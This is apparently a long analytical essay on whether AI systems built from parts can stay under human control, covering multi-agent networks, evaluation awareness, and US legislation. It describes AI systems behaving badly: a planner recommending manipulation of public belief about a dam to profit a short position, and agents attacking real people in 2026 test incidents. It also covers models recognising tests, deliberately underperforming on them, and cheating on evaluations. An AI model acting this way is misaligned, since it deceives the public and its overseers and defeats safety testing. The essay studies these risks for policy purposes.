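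Together, the three systems carry out long projects on almost any subject without human involvement. The assistant will execute some of the plans badly, so the combined system is less capable than the planner. It can still be superhuman, because the assistant can follow most of the planner's instructions, as a mediocre secretary can follow most of a brilliant adviser's.

Now suppose the planner ranks strategies purely by expected return. It recommends a short position in an electricity company, which means selling borrowed shares now in the hope of buying them back for less. It also recommends asking journalists and local officials whether the company's largest dam is safe, although nothing is wrong with it. The trader sells a million borrowed shares at $50, and the assistant sends 400 polite letters. Newspapers report that officials are looking into the dam, the price falls to $40, and the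 fund makes about $10 million.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagined a cruder version, in which a single system with internet access learns to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It could raise the value of a short position by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

In the pension fund, every system did its job. The planner answered a question, the assistant wrote nothing false, and the trader got good prices. People could easily have overpowered the assistant, but they had no reason to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies a general lesson from safety engineering that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the behavior of the whole also depends on how they interact.

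### Why approving the parts is not enough

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the point with a small example. Two agents each have one of the two capabilities that a forbidden capability requires, so they can reach it together but not alone. At the fund, the two ingredients are a short position and a way to make the public doubt a company. An inspector who asked only what each leads to by itself would find nothing wrong.

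According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), even a perfect inspector could not draw up a correct list of safe agents. For example, suppose that agents A1 and A2 each hold the first half of a different password, and that B1 and B2 hold the matching second halves. A1 and B2 are harmless together, so both belong on the list, and the same is true of A2 and B1. But the list then includes both A1 and B1, which together can open an account. A regulator could prevent this by leaving off every agent that holds a first half, but that would also ban many harmless pairs.

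Testing combinations directly would take a lot of work, since 200 approved systems form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. Software engineers know well that parts can work separately and fail together, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites research on this problem going back to 1995.

These proofs show that controlling each part of a system doesn't guarantee that people control the whole. They don't show how often a combination goes wrong, and most pairs of programs surely combine harmlessly.

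### What happens to the five parts of control

The pension fund's staff could have good control over each system and much less over the three together.

| Part of control | Does it survive in the combined system? |
| --- | --- |
| Comprehensibility | Partly. Staff can read each system's records, but they have to compare all three to see why the letters went out |
| Goal modification | Partly. Staff can tell the planner to avoid short positions, but the assistant may still be working through old steps and the trader still has its old target |
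| Behavioral boundaries | Yes for a limit on one system, such as a cap on the trader's positions. No for effects that come from letters and trades together |
| Decision override | Yes for slow steps such as letters. Hardly at all for trades, which take a fraction of a second |
| Emergency shutdown | Mostly. Switching off the assistant stops new steps, but the fund still has a million shares to buy back |

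Shutdown is the control least weakened here, because every new step goes through the assistant. Shutdown would be harder if the assistant had delegated tasks to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that stopping a distributed computation requires reliably tracking all the tasks that agents have delegated elsewhere.

### The case for building from parts

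Drexler nevertheless argues that combining systems is the safer way to get general, superhuman AI. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, people would get general capability from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, so no single agent would need to be able to do everything. One of these services would develop new ones.

Engineering design is one of his examples. One component turns a conversation with the client into an informal description, and another turns that description into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. The finished designs are screened and compared before anyone builds one. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

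A client of such a system can consult two rival components, or set one to criticize another. If each of five critics spots a misleading plan 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the plan is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Drexler expects collusion among the critics to be hard, since any one of them could expose the plan. He adds that it gets harder when there are many participants with different histories and objectives, and no memory from one task to the next.

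Much depends on the critics being different. If they are five copies of one model, they may all miss the same plan, and the chance of missing it stays near 40%. Tomašev and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage that AI agents can be copies of one model, because this reduces conflict within the group. Drexler lists similarity among the things that make collusion easier.

Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a precedent for his own composite systems, in which people can monitor how AI and ordinary software work together. Some components may be black boxes, but none is close to AGI. Only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and it stays strictly controllable. He doesn't describe it as highly autonomous, so his composite is a passive, general, superhuman system made of parts. He would presumably reject the pension fund's arrangement.

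Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people could combine services into a complete AGI agent. He also expects services to routinely interact in unintended, harmful ways, though ways familiar enough for researchers to study and learn from.

### What these designs need

People have to be able to read the messages that components send each other. Aguirre acknowledges that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways that people find less intelligible, but wants human understanding to take priority. A company in a hurry might choose efficiency instead. Readable messages are also not enough on their own. Anyone could have read the 400 letters about the dam, but to see the problem, somebody had to read them together with the trading records.

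People also have to make the important decisions. Drexler thinks senior managers will want to, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He argues that speed matters a great deal in trading but much less in choosing a strategy that will last for months. The fund's trustees could pick one of five strategies each month and let the trader work quickly within it. They might then have questioned a strategy that included writing to journalists about a dam.

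The same trustees couldn't approve every step, just as the bank regulator couldn't study 200 explanations a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that human verification may become infeasible at high volumes, and that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the people doing it. So someone has to choose the right few decisions for people to concentrate on.

The hardest condition to meet is that no component should model and steer the rest. The fund's planner does this. Its plan works only because it takes into account that the assistant can send letters while the trader sells shares. Drexler would give each component only the information relevant to its task. But coordination is much of what a customer pays for. The components can be coordinated slowly by a person or inflexibly by an ordinary program with fixed stages. An AI system that does this well has to be general and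 capable, and it can act through everything it coordinates.

### General capability that nobody designed

Drexler and Aguirre describe planned systems. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned about a network that becomes general without anyone intending it. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, AGI may first appear as a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs.

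They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to analyze the trends, and A writes the summary. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone.

They expect such groups mainly for economic reasons. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper specialists and need a way to send each task to the right one. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. A network could become general gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinating program. It might not need a coordinator if agents could buy skills from each other.

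People might still do narrow expert or physical jobs in the network while the agents set the objectives. An inspector would then find many people involved but none directing the network. There might also be no clear moment when the network became general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. Testing each agent separately would miss this collective ability, a problem that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) addresses in its plans for economies of AI agents.

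The hypothesis is more convincing about generality than about superhuman capability. Connecting a translation program to a tax program produces a system that can do both jobs, but it doesn't do either better. To outperform the top experts, a network needs some very strong members or a reliable way to pick the best of many attempts. The pension fund's network had two superhuman members, but a network made only of weak agents might well stay weak at most things.

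Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks, because visible exchanges between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden workings of a single system. They would put agents in a controlled market where each has a verified owner, automatic circuit breakers halt sudden cascades, and people check outputs before they affect the outside world. They are therefore closer to Drexler than their warning suggests. But someone would have to build this market before the network became dangerous, and they acknowledge that many of its safeguards don't fully exist yet.

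Experiments on interacting agents have so far found clumsy failures rather than networks outwitting their owners. Briefly's *Destroyed servers and DoS attacks* quotes a study of agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Interactions between the agents led to destroyed servers, wasted computing resources, and minor errors that grew into system failures. Two agents talked to each other for nine days before anyone noticed. Most safety tests look at one agent at a time and would not have found these failures.

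### Ten thousand agents on one problem

For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used its Codex software to pass the best ideas from group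 to group.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They sent 2.7 million messages and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

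These agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and each of them probably had all three properties already. The result is therefore not evidence that combining many weak agents produces a superhuman one.

The run is better evidence about scale. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined work would have totaled 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Coordination seems to have helped too, since the winning group received ideas from the others. But it's unclear how much of the success came from coordination, because OpenAI doesn't report what one agent could have done with the same amount of computation, and it switched to a better version of the model partway through.

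Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents in this run as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who were able to redirect thousands of them to a new problem. Following the agents' work was harder. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, to read them all. People could trust the result because a computer had checked the proof, but the pension fund has no such check for an investment strategy.

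### Model, product or deployment?

The pension fund case is consistent with Aguirre's rule, because the combined system has all three properties and the rule allows that people may lose control of such systems. But a regulator who looks only at the parts won't know that the combined system exists.

| The rule applies to | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model | The network as its developer trained it | Loops, tools and combinations |
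| Each product | The tools and loops that the developer adds | Combinations that customers make |
| Each deployment | Everything that a customer connects | Networks that no single customer runs |

Aguirre's computation caps already cover combinations. To find the computation behind an output, an auditor counts every calculation that could have changed it, going back to the most recent point where a person significantly changed the input. For one of the fund's trades, the count includes the work of all three systems on that trade and the computation used to train them.

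That last condition is a useful test of whether people are really making the decisions. The planner's computation counts towards the trade if a trustee only clicks "approve", but not if the trustee rewrites the planner's strategy. A company could try to exploit this with superficial edits, so someone would have to define "significantly".

The accounting makes it harder to use the AI critics Drexler proposes if they are trained separately from the system they criticize. Suppose that training the fund's planner took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the fund adds a second planner, trained separately with the same amount, to criticize the first. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap of 10²⁷. A second copy of the first planner would add almost nothing to the total, because both copies come from the same training, but it would be more likely to share the first planner's mistakes.

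The cap on speed wouldn't necessarily stop a very large group either. The Navier–Stokes group produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 410,000 a second. Even if each token took 10¹³ FLOP, a deliberately high guess, the group would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to write them, or 4% of the cap. Reading could take 20 times as much computation as writing and the group would still be under the cap.

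Aguirre doesn't define what counts as one system for the three properties. The simplest repair would be to use the unit from his accounting, so that components that influence each other without significant human input count as one system. A developer's safety case for each part would then no longer be enough. The fund's arrangement would fall in tier RT-3, whose first requirement is government approval before training. But the fund connects its three systems after their training is over, so only the conditions on deployment, such as a kill switch and proof of controllability, would have any effect.

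Someone also has to be responsible for meeting those conditions. Alongside his caps and liability rules, Aguirre notes that the duty falls on those who create, provide or host models, not on end users. But the fund is an end user, and the only party that knows about all three systems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest corporate law as a model, since it can hold a firm liable for what its employees do together. Similarly, a regulator could make the combined system the responsibility of whoever connects its parts and gives them a goal.

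This would not work for a network that nobody assembled. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that a monitor that could read every agent's context would reduce the problem to one about a single agent, but that the agents may belong to different parties with separate safeguards. Aguirre's unit would also become unwieldy, because an assistant that reads a web page written by another company's AI is already influenced by that AI. A regulator would need a threshold, such as frequent exchanges in both directions, and companies could design their systems to stay just below it.

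## Assumptions that the three arguments share

All three control arguments assume that, once a regulator has decided what counts as one system, someone can find out which property it lacks. They also assume that access to the system is secure, and that people are willing and able to step in when something goes wrong.

| Assumption | Weak general agent | Narrow superhuman agent | Passive general superhuman system |
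| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can measure the missing property | Tests find its best performance at the skills that matter in a conflict with people | Tests find everything it can do, not only its main task | Tests find how well it would act if a user ran it in a loop |
| Access is secure | Nobody runs copies beyond the owner's reach | Nobody removes the limits on its actions | Nobody connects it to tools |
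| People step in | They stop it when it misbehaves | They withdraw it from situations where it fails | They turn down bad advice |

A developer who claims one of these safe harbors has to give evidence only about the first row.

Some of Aguirre's examples also include safety in their descriptions. His weak general agent is a "trustworthy" assistant, and he calls AlphaGo "very controllable". The label doesn't weaken the AlphaGo example, because confinement to a Go board already explains why people can control it. But a trustworthy assistant might be safe even if it were highly capable, so that example doesn't show that weakness keeps people in control. A weak, untrustworthy assistant would be a fairer test.

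### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before their release. On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

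Some AI models suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

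The 96% figure is hard to interpret without the matching figure for ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested in 96% of its everyday work, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that suspects a test may also still do its best.

There is some evidence that suspecting a test can change a model's behavior. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes putting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

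*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Stating the right objective and stating a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's result, because the sentence added in that test also revealed what the benchmark measured.

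A test can make a model look less safe or more capable than it is. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may seem to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

For a safety case, though, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. A developer who overestimates a weak model loses a safe harbor that the model deserved, but one who underestimates a strong model gets a safe harbor for a system that people may be unable to control. A high score is fairly good evidence of capability if testers have ruled out cheating, but a low score is evidence of inability only if the model tried.

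Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 30% chance of being strong before anyone tests it. A weak model always fails the test, and a strong one fails by bad luck 2% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is strong drops to

0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7) ≈ 0.8%

Now suppose that a strong model also has a 40% chance of recognizing the test and failing on purpose. It then fails 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 41.2% of the time, and the chance that a model that failed is strong becomes

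0.3 × 0.412 / (0.3 × 0.412 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

Repeating the test hardly helps if a strong model recognizes either all the tests or none of them. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the model is strong is still almost 15%. If strong models never recognized tests, two failures would reduce that chance to about 0.02%. The same calculation applies to passivity, with "could act autonomously" in place of "strong".

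A model that can recognize a test and deliberately fail it in a convincing way isn't weak in the sense that the overpowering argument requires, because it has some of the situational awareness and skill at evading oversight that would help it in a conflict with people. An inspector who sees only the low score can't know this.

To address this, testers can train a copy of the model on a few good solutions and check whether its score rises by more than those examples could explain. They can also make tests look more like real work, or compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Comparing with real use comes too late for a new system, because the developer has to submit the safety case before those records exist.

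Narrow systems are less prone to the problem if their developers train them from scratch. A program trained only to play Go has no information about tests, so it can't deliberately fail one. A narrow product made from a general model might be able to, and an inspector would have to check whether it really lacked knowledge of other subjects.

### Who can reach the system, and what it can reach

The 2026 break-ins showed how much depends on a system's connections to the outside world. Even AISI had to pause its riskiest hacking tests after the incident it reported in August, in which agents used their internet access against real people. By October 1 the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had help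 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could by then resume most of its testing. The first phase of repairs took less than two months, which is mildly encouraging, but a hospital that buys an ordering agent won't have several teams of security researchers to make such repairs.

Security also has to stop people from stealing the systems. Someone who steals a weak agent can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A thief can remove the wrapper from a narrow system, or put a passive one in a loop. A developer that makes all three kinds of system may well store them on the same servers, and one theft could then invalidate all three safety cases.

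### Handing over decisions to systems that obey

People could also stop using the control they have. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
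2. AI systems take over more of this work because they do it better or more cheaply. Each replacement looks sensible by itself.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose some of their means of pressure, such as going on strike.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that have become rich from AI can lobby for rules that favor further replacement.

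Every system may obey its owner throughout. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them.

Competition can produce this result even if everyone foresees it. Suppose that 100 companies can each save $1 million a year by handing their decisions over to AI. Each handover also weakens people's influence over the economy, at a cost of $3 million that falls equally on all 100 companies. A company that hands over gains $1 million and bears only $30,000 of the cost it causes. So all of them do it, and each bears $3 million in costs from the 100 handovers, which leaves it $2 million worse off.

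The ability to intervene can also weaken over time. Stopping a suspicious system is worthwhile if p × H is greater than K, where p is the chance that something is seriously wrong, H is the harm if it is, and K is the cost of stopping. Suppose H is $2 million for the hospital's ordering agent. In the first year, staff still know how to order supplies themselves, and stopping the agent costs $10,000, so they should stop it if p is above 0.5%. Ten years later those staff have left, stopping the agent costs $1 million, and the threshold has risen to 50%. The off switch still works, but people now have good reason not to use it unless something is probably seriously wrong.

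None of this strictly refutes the three control arguments, which are about whether people can control a particular system. All three could hold even if people lost their influence over society as a whole. But surely people wanted control of each system in order to keep that influence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are much more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They point out that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Companies already use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs to manage machines that are faster and stronger than their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.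 They also think businesses will have their own reasons to insist on control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes.

Driverless taxis support this last point. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept growing, but regulators were still able to take its cars off California's freeways in 2026.

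Pressure from customers and regulators is a better answer to accidents than to gradual disempowerment, because they react to mistakes they can see, such as an injured pedestrian. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about systems that work well, which nobody has an obvious reason to withdraw. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take would help only if people used the time to choose which decisions to keep for themselves.

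A law that required a person to make certain decisions would bind all 100 companies, so none would lose business by complying. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that legislators have to pass such a law while they still depend on voters. A hospital can keep K down by having its staff order supplies by hand for one week a year, much as airline pilots practice flying without the autopilot. This practice costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to cancel it.

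Passive systems have the same problem, even if no one adds a loop that lets them act on their own. People who nearly always follow a system's good advice have in effect let it make the decision.

### When the arguments fail together

The three arguments share assumptions, so a single false assumption could make them all wrong. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. The table compares unrelated errors, errors that all come from one shared assumption, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, a shared assumption has a 3% chance of being false and each argument has about a 2.1% chance of failing for a reason of its own, so each argument's total chance of being wrong is still 5%.

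| What causes the errors | At least one argument is wrong | All three are wrong | A second argument is wrong, given that the first is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reasons | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Partly a shared assumption | 8.9% | 3.0% | 61% |
| Only a shared assumption | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The last column matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose people lose control of several weak agents, and a regulator responds by telling companies to use passive systems instead. This plan is reasonable if the arguments' errors are unrelated. In the middle row, however, the argument for passive systems is more likely to be wrong than right after that loss of control.

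The regulator would therefore have to find the cause before relying on another pair of properties. If the weak agents escaped control because thousands of copies kept trying until one succeeded, that would be little evidence about whether oracles can be controlled. If the agents had hidden their abilities from testers, every approval based on similar tests would be in doubt, including those for passive systems. Approvals for Go programs and protein predictors could probably remain in place.

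Shared errors also weaken the safeguards meant to limit the damage. Companies often have one advanced AI agent monitor another. If an inspector approved both using the same flawed test, the monitor may be no more reliable than the agent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood, which makes this risk hard to quantify.

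The middle row is probably closest to the truth. Theft and gradual handover threaten all three pairs, while test recognition mainly threatens the two that rely on tests of general models. Each argument also has problems of its own. For example, self-fulfilling forecasts affect only systems whose answers change what people do.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Legislators don't have to accept the three arguments as a package, and two American bills treat the pairs differently. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

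- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

Like Aguirre's rule, this definition requires autonomy, but it combines generality and capability in one condition and adds self-modification. A system that had all of Aguirre's properties but could not modify itself would not meet this definition.

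A passive system also falls outside the definition, unless someone could easily modify it to meet all the conditions. A short loop of code might well make a superhuman language model autonomous. Whether the system could modify itself is a separate question, and the word "potentially" is open to many interpretations.

The classification has few direct consequences, because S. 2938 doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for any system whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before they could deploy such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. This requirement would apply to systems with any of the three permitted pairs if their training exceeded that threshold. The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

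S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which an AI system operates beyond the scope that people intended, whether or not the system is superintelligent. The 2026 break-ins would count, and so could a similar episode with a weak or narrow agent. The bill also addresses part of the measurement problem. Its definition of "scheming behavior" covers a system that hides its true capabilities, and it provides for blind evaluations where feasible.

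Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. They announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system that meets either would be illegal to develop or deploy. The first covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

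The first test doesn't mention autonomy, so the ban would cover a passive system that is general and superhuman. Under the summary's wording, it would also cover an oracle that only matches human ability. But the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Under that wording, the first test would not cover an oracle that only matched people.

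The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Any one of these could apply to a system with a permitted pair of Aguirre's properties, or even to a system with only one.

| Type of system | S. 2938 | Sanders–Casar bill |
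| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak general agent | Not superintelligence; testing if training exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Outside the first test; illegal if it has a precursor characteristic, such as the capacity to deceive |
| Narrow superhuman agent | The same | Outside the first test; illegal if, for example, it can help people design weapons |
| Passive general superhuman system | The same, unless an easy modification would give it all the listed characteristics | Illegal under the first test |

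Sanders and Casar's approach avoids having to decide whether an oracle is really passive, which is an advantage because users can easily add a loop. But people would lose the use of oracles that they could have controlled. The precursor characteristics may also cover a very wide range of systems, since today's chatbots can already deceive people to some extent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors might not see this as a problem, because their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

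Cappelletti gives the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

A definition that leaves out autonomy still requires measuring capability. Enforcing the Sanders–Casar ban would require establishing whether a model matches or exceeds people, and a model that deliberately did badly on the test could appear to be legal. The testing duty in S. 2938 is harder to avoid in this way because it depends on how much computation the developer used, which a model can't change by giving wrong answers. But the amount of computation only determines who has to take the tests, and the tests must still measure what the model can do.
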